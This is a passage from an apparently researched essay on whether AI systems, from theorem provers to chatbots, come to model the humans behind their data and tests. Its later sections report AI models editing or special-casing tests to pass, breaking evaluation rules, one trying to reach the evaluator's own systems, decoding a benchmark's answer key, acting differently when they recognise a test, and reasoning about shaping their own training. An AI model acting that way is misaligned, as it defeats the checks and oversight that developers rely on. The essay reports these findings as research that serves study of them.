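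Editing a model through this channel changed its answers about the user. For example, to make the model answer as if a male user were female, the researchers pushed the activations along the difference between the average male and average female user. Across 86 such changes, the edits flipped 78% of the answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 21% for a standard way of editing activations and 13% for random changes of the same size. The edits could also change a story's protagonist or a film recommendation while the request stayed the same. They worked less well in the other two models, though still better than standard editing. In Llama, they also changed 37% of the answers about attributes the researchers had not targeted.

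These interventions are the best reply to the sceptic. Word counts may explain why a probe can predict a user's class, but they can't explain why the answers change when the words stay the same and only the activations differ. The interventions also show that information about the user affects what the chatbots do, whereas the language model in the rock-paper-scissors experiments predicted its opponent well but didn't use the prediction.

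The edits do not show how a model formed its estimate of the user, and it may well have added up many small associations between words and kinds of people. But a person who guesses a stranger's age from a letter also has only the words to go on, and an association that improves prediction already counts as a statistical human model. The objection is therefore more about the grade of the human model than about whether there is one. Much of the evidence concerns broad categories such as age and class. The answers about emotional state and intent are at the psychological grade, but a choice between "benign" and "adversarial" describes what somebody wants very coarsely.

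### When nobody wrote the data

Information about the writer helps a language model predict text only where the writer affects the words. If a document lists the digits of π, the next digit is the same whoever typed it, so knowing about the typist doesn't improve the prediction. Most text does depend on its writer, so a system trained on a broad collection of text will acquire models of humans. A theorem prover that starts from a text-trained model may keep these models even where its work doesn't need them.

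For the same paper, Garg also trained small transformer networks on results from imaginary scientific studies that a random number generator, not a person, had produced. Each network had to estimate an overall effect from several studies. Weighting the studies correctly depends on how much the true effect varies between them, which the data did not state. In the largest network, a probe recovered the amount of variation about 84% as well as the best possible estimate from the same data.

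The network inferred a hidden cause of its data because doing so improved its predictions, much as a language model infers a writer. But the hidden cause was a variance, and the network learned nothing about people. The evidence from language models shows that predicting what people produce leads a system to model people, but it gives no reason to expect the same of a system that predicts winds or the shapes of proteins.

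## Proving theorems with and without human data

Mathematics is the most promising place to look for a capable system that has no model of humans. Whether there are infinitely many primes does not depend on anything about people, and a computer can check a proof without human help. Yet the AI systems behind the most famous mathematical results of 2026 had learned from vast amounts of human writing. A system can end up modeling people even when its task doesn't require it, because the easiest way to become good at the task is to learn from what people have written.

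### How a proof checker works

About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof without mentioning mathematicians. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates his definition of a proof as a list of formal statements that ends with the theorem. Each statement must either belong to a fixed set of axioms or follow from two earlier statements, as B follows from A and "A implies B". A program, or a person who knows no mathematics, can check the list by comparing symbols.

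*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) names Lean as the most popular such program among mathematicians. Lean uses type theory, in which every expression has a type; 3, for instance, has the type "natural number". A statement is a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. Lean checks a proof by working out its type and comparing that type with the statement.

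Some of this work is plain calculation. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and an operation S that gives the next number, and it defines addition by two rules:

n + 0 = n

n + S(m) = S(n + m)

To check that 2 + 2 = 4, it applies the rules until nothing is left to add:

2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4

Long proofs are impractical to write by hand at this level of detail, so people and AI systems write short commands, such as one that starts an argument by induction, and Lean expands them into a complete proof. A small component called the kernel then checks the proof, and the result doesn't depend on who or what produced it.

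Programming errors are the weak point of proof checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models became very good at finding such errors in 2026, and that several were found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. An AI agent rewarded for every accepted proof might exploit an error instead of proving anything, though Breitner had not seen one do so without being asked. He wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false proof. An agent hunting for errors would need information about the code, but hardly any about the programmer.

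Proving a given statement in Lean is a *formal task*, one in which explicit rules fix the inputs, the permitted moves and the test of success. Lean is the *checker*, the program that decides whether an answer counts as correct. If V is its verdict on a statement T and a proposed proof P, then T and P leave no uncertainty about V:

H(V | T, P) = 0, so I(V; Y | T, P) = 0

for any fact Y about people.

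A prover still has to find the proof. With unlimited time, a machine could try every possible proof, but a real one must guess which moves are promising. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with 50 possible moves at each step. There are then about 10³⁴ sequences to try. Narrowing the choice to three moves per step leaves about 3.5 billion. Human proofs are a good guide because they record which moves worked. But the useful information in them is about mathematics, and a prover could also get it from its own successful attempts.

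Knowledge about people does help a prover in Lean in one small way. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems, and Hales puts the number of contributors at over 700. They named the theorem that a × b = b × a "mul_comm". A prover that has learned their naming habits can guess the name of a theorem it needs, so a statistical model of humans saves it some time. It doesn't need that model if it has a tool that searches the library by content. All the proofs would remain valid if somebody replaced every name in the library with a random number.

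### Geometry from random diagrams

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system from January 2024, learned to prove school geometry theorems from computer-generated problems. This is human-free training, which uses only data from rules or simulation, with no human examples, text or ratings. Trinh, Wu and colleagues described the method in *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations*.

A program drew almost a billion random diagrams of points, lines and circles. A deduction engine deduced facts from each diagram and traced each fact back to the parts of the diagram it depended on. This produced about 100 million distinct theorems with proofs. About nine million of the proofs needed a point that the theorem did not mention.

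Finding such extra points is the hard part of geometry. To show that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, for example, one can mark the midpoint of the third side and join it to the opposite corner, which splits the triangle into two matching halves. The deduction engine can't add this midpoint on its own, so AlphaGeometry uses a small language model trained from scratch on the generated proofs. When the engine gets stuck, the model proposes a new point and the engine tries again.

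Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It solved 25, compared with 10 for the best earlier program and an average of 25.9 for human gold medallists. The deduction engine alone solved 14. It solved 25 when the small network, trained without human data, suggested the extra points, but only 15 when the suggestions came from GPT-4, which had learned from human text and was the most capable general model of the time. With rules of thumb that people had devised, it solved 18.

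People supplied the deduction rules and the list of permitted constructions, and they translated the olympiad problems into the system's language. These inputs contain little information about people. The more serious limitation is that the method depends on an engine that can work out most of what follows from a diagram, and number theory has no such engine.

### Starting from axioms alone

Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues presented in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), starts with even less human data. It receives the axioms of a field and a formal language for writing proofs, and its neural network starts with random weights. It is given no problems to practise on, so it invents its own.

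The network writes a conjecture one symbol at a time, choosing only among symbols that can still lead to a well-formed statement. It then searches for a proof. Most early attempts fail, but a failed attempt often proves something else, and Minimo trains on these other results as if they had been the goal. It measures a conjecture's difficulty by the probability the network gave the proof it found, with a lower probability meaning a harder conjecture. If the proof took three decisions and the network gave the right one a probability of 1/4 each time, the proof had a probability of 1/64, or six bits of difficulty. Training then steers the network towards conjectures that are hard for it but still provable.

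Poesia and colleagues tried this in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. The conjectures became harder over successive rounds, and the system became better at proving them. It also improved at proving theorems that people had written for textbooks and teaching material, which it had never practised on. These theorems were well below olympiad level.

Minimo, like the self-play driving policy, has to take account of another agent, because a good conjecture is one that its own prover can only just prove. But simulated drivers share aims and roads with human drivers, so a model of them partly fits people. A model of which logical formulas are hard for a particular network to prove has much less to do with human behaviour.

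### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof combines human material with practice against a checker. *Nature* published the paper on its olympiad results in November 2025, according to a timeline by Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. The paper, by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, describes training in several stages:

- A network with three billion parameters learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of computer code and mathematical text.
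- It then learned from about 300,000 individual proof steps in Mathlib.
- Another language model translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements in Lean. A translation could differ from the original problem and still be good practice.
- In the longest stage, the network tried to prove or disprove these statements, using a search based on AlphaZero's. It earned a reward when Lean accepted a proof, with a penalty for each step.

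For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates millions of variants of the problem and trains on them before it returns to the original. At the 2024 olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Human experts translated the problems into Lean, and the system took up to three days on some of them, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

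AlphaProof's final training stage, practice with Lean, does not reward information about people, so any model of humans in AlphaProof comes from the earlier stages. Mathematical text and code reveal less about their writers than Reddit comments do, but they still reflect habits of explanation and naming, and include some questions from confused students. Practice with Lean does not penalise a network for keeping such information, except when it takes up capacity that proofs could use.

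AlphaProof also bears on Garrabrant's point that human judgements of process bring in information about people. Shah had agreed, assuming there is no good way to judge reasoning steps without involving humans. In formal mathematics, Lean does this by checking every step against fixed rules. These checks don't show whether a valid step is promising, but AlphaProof learned that from which of its attempts eventually succeeded.

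### The general models of 2026

General language models produced the results of 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers of new mathematics. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman notes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that OpenAI's models worked for an average of three hours on each result. About 290 of the papers came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean.

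AI systems have also become good at translating existing proofs into Lean. A human team needed about 20 work-years to write a formal proof, about 500,000 lines long, of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Hales reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, has 13 million lines and took 11 days.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros govern how irregularly the primes are spread.

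Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how they divided the work. Alpöge had them work on combining two quite different ideas, which already worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then took the lead. One step of the proof studies a sum over the numbers up to X by repeatedly applying a transformation called a theta lift. Claude proposed applying it √X times in a row, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. The argument descends from one that Stepanov used for the function field version of the hypothesis.

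The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), all 175,187 files compiled, the proof depends on Lean's three standard axioms, and an independently written checker accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

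Two weeks later, OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, along with a proof in Lean. The conjecture held that any smooth space that can be stretched continuously into a four-dimensional sphere can also be turned into one smoothly, without creases. In the main paper, the model constructs a space for which this fails. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) cites a build report in which Lean accepted the central theorem. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, adds that the Lean proof covers only the existence of such a space, not the papers' other results, and uses a different method. The main paper distinguishes the new space from the ordinary sphere with Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, while the Lean proof counts solutions to equations from mathematical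 physics.

Neither company has published full details of how it trained these models. But developers first train such models on huge collections of text, most of it written by people, and then reward them for correct answers and useful work. OpenAI's model also wrote its papers in English, which it could not have learned from practice with a checker. These systems therefore contain models of humans, as does any system trained on a broad collection of text.

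It is harder to say whether those models of humans contributed to the proofs. Claude had to understand Alpöge's suggestions, and knowledge of how mathematicians express themselves makes this easier. That knowledge helps the collaboration, but a system given only the formal statement would not need it.

Much of what the models learned from human writing is also not about people. 范 (2026), in *AI稱推翻四維龐加萊猜想 6篇待審*, reports that the Stanford topologist Ciprian Manolescu was excited by the Poincaré papers, partly because they use his research. A model that has learned Manolescu's theorems has learned facts about four-dimensional spaces. It would have a model of humans only if it also had information about him or his colleagues, such as which methods they tend to try. A system can therefore depend heavily on human data even though the part it needs contains very little about humans. The difficulty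 for developers is that the same papers contain both the mathematics and information about mathematicians.

### Shah's bet

In their 2021 conversation, Garrabrant told Shah that he wanted to know whether superhuman work in science and mathematics was possible without humans, even if he didn't yet know what to do with the answer. Shah thought it almost certainly was, and gave AlphaFold as an example. But he would probably bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without human examples, because it would have to go through something like evolution to learn how. He argued that learning from people is so much easier that it would probably be the best approach in most cases.

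Garrabrant replied that developers could shorten the process by building in what they know about good reasoning. They could draw on ideas about how an ideal reasoner should decide, without having to copy how people actually decide. Shah agreed that this would help a bit. He suspected there is more to learn from people than Garrabrant thought, but he wasn't confident.

Shah's bet has done well, since every general system behind the results above learned from human text first. DeepMind's choices are especially good evidence. The company had already shown with AlphaZero that a system can master a game without human examples, yet it used human text, proofs and problems when it turned to mathematics beyond geometry. Mathematics should also be the part of science where Garrabrant's view is most likely to hold, because biology and chemistry have no checker that can judge every step.

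However, this evidence only concerns how expensive it is to train without human data. Minimo proved simple textbook theorems while text-trained models proved the Riemann hypothesis, but Minimo was a small academic project, and nobody knows how far its method would get with the computing power of a leading AI company. Go programs also learned from human games until AlphaGo Zero showed that they didn't need to. Shah's argument doesn't require human-free training to be impossible, only that developers will find it much cheaper to train on human data, as they have so far.

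Garrabrant's hope has more support in narrow fields. AlphaGeometry came close to the average gold medallist without training on human proofs. Developers may also be able to reach more general ability indirectly. They could take the millions of lines of formal proof that text-trained models have now written, replace the names with random numbers, and train a new network on nothing else. The new network would learn a great deal of mathematics and hardly anything about people. It is unclear how much of the text-trained models' ability it would retain, since those models can also draw on informal ideas that never appear in the final proof.

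### Which theorems and which definitions

A checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but most true statements are uninteresting. For example, about 10⁸⁰ of them give the sum of two 40-digit numbers. Knowing something about mathematicians helps to pick out the statements they care about.

A machine could find some good problems without that knowledge. Hundreds of published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, so a system that rated statements by how many others follow from them would rate it highly. Minimo's standard, that a conjecture should be hard but provable, does not refer to people either, though a long and pointless calculation can meet it. Problems can also interest people for historical reasons. The four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is famous partly because Henri Poincaré asked a similar question about the three-dimensional sphere in 1904, a question Grigori Perelman answered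 a century later. To predict which result would make the news, a system would need to take this history into account.

A good definition shortens many statements. If a concept takes 200 symbols to spell out and appears in 1,000 theorems, giving it a one-symbol name saves nearly 200,000 symbols. A program can measure such savings without any information about people. But people also want concepts they can picture and teach, and a machine with a much larger memory may do well with definitions that no person could work with. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large programme to put mathematics into formal language but warns that doing it badly, in a rush, would probably cause lasting damage.

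People also have to decide whether a formal definition captures what they meant. Before Alpöge's proof appeared, the project behind *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had produced a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, and experts had examined it carefully. Other statements have been checked less thoroughly. The Xena blog gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system has proved in Lean. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Lean can't check whether a definition matches what mathematicians mean by a term, because what they mean is a fact about mathematicians.

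### Whether anyone can follow the proof

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people must be able to share and understand a proof and gain insight from it. By that definition, Alpöge's library is not yet a proof. A system that only has to satisfy the checker has no reason to model people, but one that has to meet De Toffoli and Duede's standard must have information about its readers.

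The Riemann proof shows how large the gap between verifying a proof and understanding it can be. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that the proof is longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a version in ordinary mathematical language would take about 60,000 pages. Alpöge first gave a figure of more than 250,000, which he later called a joke, and he suspects that most of the material is unnecessary. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but he says that until he has studied the proof himself, this belief is basically an appeal to authority.

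Experts can sometimes close the gap. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that they have already worked through an AI proof of a weaker statement. Programs can also help by removing unnecessary steps. According to Hales, pruning cut a formal proof by the company Math Inc. about packing spheres in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. Pruning requires no model of humans, because a program can count lines and Lean can confirm that the shorter proof still works.

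Explaining a proof, unlike shortening it, depends on what the audience knows. In Lean, an author can use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about products of vectors, without proving it again because it is in the library, which a program can check. In a lecture, the author can skip the proof only if the audience already knows it. A system that writes for first-year students has to predict which steps they will find obvious, which requires a behavioural human model. If a student is stuck because she has misunderstood a definition, the system also has to work out what she thinks it means.

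## What puzzles and tests reveal about the people who wrote them

Even when a proof checker is the only judge of an answer, a person chose the theorem and somebody translated it into formal language. *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Kumar and Garrabrant, lists this among the obstacles to building AI without human models, and argues that even tasks that seem independent of people reveal a little about the human motives behind them. An abstract puzzle carries information about its designer, especially if the designer built it to stand in for a problem people care about.

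Sudoku is a simple example. The rules require only that every row, column and box contain each digit from 1 to 9. They don't require a grid to have a single solution, but people who publish sudokus make sure it does, and experienced solvers use this fact. Suppose four empty cells form the corners of a rectangle that spans two boxes. If they held only 2s and 7s, swapping the digits would give a second solution, so at least one of the four must hold a different digit.

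A solver who uses this trick has a thin statistical model of the people who set sudokus. A program doesn't need that model, because the printed digits determine the answer and the program can search for it. Knowing about the setter only saves work here. It is more useful when a solver can't get the answer from the question alone.

### The most that a task can leak

Information theory limits how much a system can learn about people in this way. Let H be the facts about people, D everything that went into the system, including its design as well as its data, and M the finished system. If people affect the system only through D, then

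I(H; M) ≤ I(H; D)

This is called the data-processing inequality. To see why it holds, one can write the information that D and M together contain about H in two ways:

I(H; D) + I(H; M | D) = I(H; M) + I(H; D | M)

The second term on the left is zero because M is connected to people only through D. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(H; M) can't be larger than I(H; D). This means a learning method can't create information about people, though it can lose some.

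Developers' design choices add information about their own taste to a system. If they try 1,000 versions and keep the one whose results they like best, they add up to ten bits. Kumar and Garrabrant describe a similar effect in their transit example. Developers who reject odd-looking designs and then repair the system that produced them bias the process towards designs that get past them, even if the system never models anyone. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this much less worrying than a system that uses a human model to look for designs people will approve of, because the developers' inspections exert a weaker pressure and happen less often.

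The limit is usually high. Picking out one person from eight billion takes 33 bits, and a page of prose contains far more, although most of it concerns the subject matter. The inequality also doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. For example, an encrypted diary may contain all its owner's secrets and still be unreadable to any existing program.

### An examiner who favours C

Suppose an examiner writes questions with four options, and makes C the right answer 40% of the time and each of the other letters 20% of the time. Someone who always chooses C scores 40%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They can find this strategy by counting past answers, without understanding the examiner's psychology or why the examiner favors C.

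The habit is worth a lot of marks but very few bits. If all four letters were equally likely, each answer would carry two bits of uncertainty. With this examiner, the uncertainty is

0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) + 3 × 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 1.92 bits

The habit therefore reveals less than 0.08 of a bit of information per question. Even a task that reveals very little about its author can let a system do much better than chance.

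A system can discover an examiner's habit of favoring C without seeing an answer key. If it knows the answers to 80 of 100 four-option questions, and 32 of those answers are C, it can choose C for the remaining 20 and expect to get eight right, instead of the five it would expect from guessing at random. Its knowledge of the subject helps it learn about the examiner. But the more it knows, the fewer questions it has to guess, and a system that knows every answer gains nothing from knowing the habit.

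Real answer keys tend to be better balanced. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) includes a baseline that ignores the question and always picks the option that was most often right in training. This baseline scored about 28% on 3,842 questions.

### Answering without the question

The wording of the options in a multiple-choice question can reveal much more about the right answer than their order. Suppose the options are 3 metres, 30 metres, 5 metres and 3 seconds. Someone who hasn't seen the question should choose 3 metres. Examiners often write wrong options by changing one feature of the right one, and 3 metres is the only option that is one change away from each of the others.

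In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models the options from three sets of multiple-choice questions, without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the models did better than always choosing the most common answer, in one case by 33 percentage points. The researchers found no evidence that memorised questions alone explained the results. The appeal of each option on its own did not fully explain them either, so the models were probably comparing the options with each other. Sometimes a model could work out the missing question from the options.

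*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can score up to 70% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, without seeing the question. It also reports a score of 51% on MMMU Pro, a test with questions about images, without the image or the question. MMMU Pro has ten options per question, so guessing would score 10%.

The paper adds that the problem seems to get worse when test writers use language models to write the options. A system that learns to spot those options learns the habits of a language model, and it learns about people only to the extent that the model writes like them.

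A model that can answer from the options alone doesn't necessarily do so when it also has the question. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested 12 models on 820 questions put together to catch those that relied on the options. None appeared to do so when it could also see the question. The author's habits matter less to a system that can answer the question itself, as with the examiner who favours C.

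### Mistakes in statements and tests

Authors also make mistakes, which remain in the formal tasks they write. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this when translating a hard theorem into Lean can end up with an easy or false one.

Sometimes the mistake is in the original statement of a problem. Paul Erdős posed a problem about sums of powers in three papers, but left out an important condition in two of them. In late 2025 Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved the version without the condition within hours. Terence Tao pointed out that this version followed from a known result, a connection nobody had noticed. Aristotle didn't need information about Erdős to benefit from his slip, because it only had to prove the statement it was given.

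For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks that each had a written description and a set of tests for the finished code, and deliberately used a language model to make the tests contradict the description. If a function was supposed to turn 2 into 4, an altered test might require 5. The researchers told coding agents to follow the description and to stop and report any faulty test, so an agent could pass only by breaking its instructions.

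In a collection of tasks based on large software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of those with a single altered value and 54% of those where two tests contradicted each other. In a second collection, of short, self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with an altered value. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the tested cases as exceptions.

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the agents' success at passing the altered tests fell almost to zero. The description contained no information about which value had changed, so by the data-processing inequality, no processing of the description could provide any. An agent that can read the tests needs no model of whoever wrote them, and in this experiment the mistakes did not come from a person.

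The agents' instructions also had a large effect. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate was 92% with loosely worded instructions and 1% with the strictest ones. In the larger projects, letting GPT-5 end the task by asking for human help cut its rate from 54% to 9%. So GPT-5 could act on what the author wanted, at least when the author spelled it out.

Models released in 2026 still look for such shortcuts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks models to break into simulated computer systems within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to break those rules. It found no clear link between capability and cheating, whereas the more capable models in ImpossibleBench generally cheated more. One of AISI's tasks was accidentally impossible, and the model attempting it was so persistent that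 it tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems from an outside service.

The evaluation organisation METR recorded its highest rate of cheating by a public model when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the cheating made the results almost unusable. METR estimates how long a software task a model can handle, and its estimate for this model ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

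### Reasoning about what the testers want

A system needs information about a test to exploit a mistake in it, but reasoning about what the testers want also takes information about people. The resulting behaviour may look the same. Researchers can distinguish the two by leaving the mistake in place and changing what they tell the system about the testers.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with two of Anthropic's models. The task offered a tempting shortcut, and the researcher added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the older Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The line contained nothing about the shortcut itself, so it could help only a system with some information about what people who measure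 behaviour want to see. The older model exploited the task about as often whoever was watching. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from one environment.

Ordinary training may encourage models to learn about their graders. In reinforcement learning, a grader decides how much reward each answer gets, so a model that can predict what the grader will accept gets more reward, even if the task is arithmetic. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario, such as considering whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code.

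Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a stage in the training of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed only at improving its capabilities and included no alignment tasks. Over this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning does not explain the growth in metagaming, which also rose in a test where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

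In one version of a quiz, the researchers told the model that it would not be released if it scored above a certain threshold. In another, they told it that it would not be released if it scored below the threshold. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where the model could gain by doing badly on purpose.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that metagaming may help a model earn reward in so many settings that heavy training tends to select for it. Modelling the grader would then be a case of instrumental convergence. But graders are often programs, so a guess about hidden tests may concern only software. The guess involves a model of humans when it concerns what the developers would count as a good answer, and even then it can be crude. OpenAI quotes METR's observation that GPT-5 sometimes recognised an evaluation but attributed it to the wrong organisation,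 such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya comment that the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation.

What a model writes about its graders is an incomplete guide to how they influence its actions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested two versions of a model from the o3 line. They reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts, but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The paper also cites work by Anthropic in which suppressing a model's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Like the edits to chatbots' internal models of their users, this is good evidence that the model was using the information it represented.

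Anthropic has looked for similar signs in its newer models and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. cheema objects that the card barely indicates how, or how much, the choices changed.

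Recognising a test can also help a model find information about that test. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes a model that realised it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark, and decoded the answers.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research, describes a model that took its developers' aims into account. In transcripts from standard tests, GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned about how its answers might be used to train later versions. It might consider, for instance, that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely in future. Nothing in the tasks mentioned training, and the researchers had not tried to prompt such reasoning.

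GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted it to have. This is a psychological model of people who do not appear in the task. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. But the model presumably learned from text what developers are and how they train models. A prover like Minimo, which starts from axioms and random weights, might exploit an error in its rules, but it has no comparable source of information about the person who made it.

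### How much a few clues can support

A system that had never read about people would have to learn about them from small clues, such as the puzzles they set. Writers on AI disagree about how much a very intelligent system could learn from so little evidence.

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that a capable system could learn a lot about people from the puzzles and tests they give it. In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140 and notices stars flickering in a pattern that encodes a grid of about four million bits. A similar grid arrives every ten years. By studying each one for a decade, people work out much of the physics of the universe that sent them. Millennia later, the senders try to teach humanity a sign for "rock", and people conclude that the senders are not very bright. Humanity then infers the senders' psychology and eventually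 deceives them.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein was nowhere near making efficient use of his data. In the story's most famous claim, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. Yudkowsky accepts that one bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and that it provides no information about a quantity with which it is uncorrelated. But he thinks these limits are far above anything people achieve.

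titotal, a computational physicist, replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The reply grants that the first few frames are very informative. Two pictures of a slightly rotated apple could suggest solid objects in three dimensions, and a third could suggest acceleration. After that, the returns diminish quickly, because frame 2,001 contains almost nothing that the first 2,000 did not.

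Some facts leave no usable trace in such a film. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. A viewer who knew nothing of the Earth would see the apples fall side by side without moving towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's theory. Simpler explanations would also fit, such as that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Physicists had to build special equipment to isolate the force of gravity between two objects in a laboratory, and titotal argues that intelligence cannot make up for observations of the wrong kind.

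titotal also included a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invited readers to think about how a superintelligence could derive relativity from them. Both turned out to be computer graphics, made with software that contained no theory of gravity. The pictures held more information about the people who made them than about the laws of physics.

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly discussing different claims. Yudkowsky wrote that relativity would be under consideration, perhaps not as the leading hypothesis, while titotal mostly asks whether the data could make it probable. A system can't make much use of a model of humans until the data make that model probable, because one possibility among millions will hardly affect its choices.

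The examiner who favours C shows how much depends on what a system already knows. Compare the hypothesis that this examiner makes C right 40% of the time with the hypothesis that all letters are equally likely. If four of the first ten answers are C, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis change by a factor of

(0.4/0.25)⁴ × (0.2/0.25)⁶ ≈ 1.7

If 40 of the first 100 answers are C, the factor is about 220. A system that initially gave the habit a 50% probability would now give it more than 99%. A system that initially gave it 0.1%, because it had no information about examiners and many other patterns to consider, would now give it only about 18%.

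Language models already know a lot about people, which helps them infer who wrote a text. GPT-4 placed a writer in Melbourne from just a mention of a "hook turn" because it had already learned where drivers make such turns. titotal's objections are more serious for a system trained only on formal puzzles. It could learn that sudokus have one solution, but many kinds of author, including a computer program, would produce such puzzles.

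### Hiding information about people

Developers might try to keep a system in the second position by withholding information about people. Paul Christiano considered this in 2021. He worried that systems would learn to answer questions by predicting what a human would say, instead of giving the answer they have reason to believe. Both methods can earn the same approval in training. If the system knew nothing about humans, it would have no model of them to start from, so honest answers might be easier to learn.

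Christiano doubted that developers could hide enough information about people. The things people make contain information about how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. He thought a moderate leak might be harmless but said it would make him quite uncomfortable. The training questions and approved answers may also contain enough information to work out how humans see the world, and developers can't withhold those without giving up the training.

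He also worried more generally about relying on secrecy. The facts developers want to hide stay the same while the systems they want to hide them from keep improving, so a filter that removes everything today's models could use may leave plenty that later models could use.

An experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) supports this worry. They further trained a language model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a number. Afterwards, the model could identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions, although no training example had named it. One distance puts a city somewhere on a circle, and three are normally enough to locate it. The model already knew geography well, which gave it the same sort of advantage as a system that expects examiners to favour a letter. They also found this kind of inference unreliable,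 especially when smaller models had to learn complicated structures.

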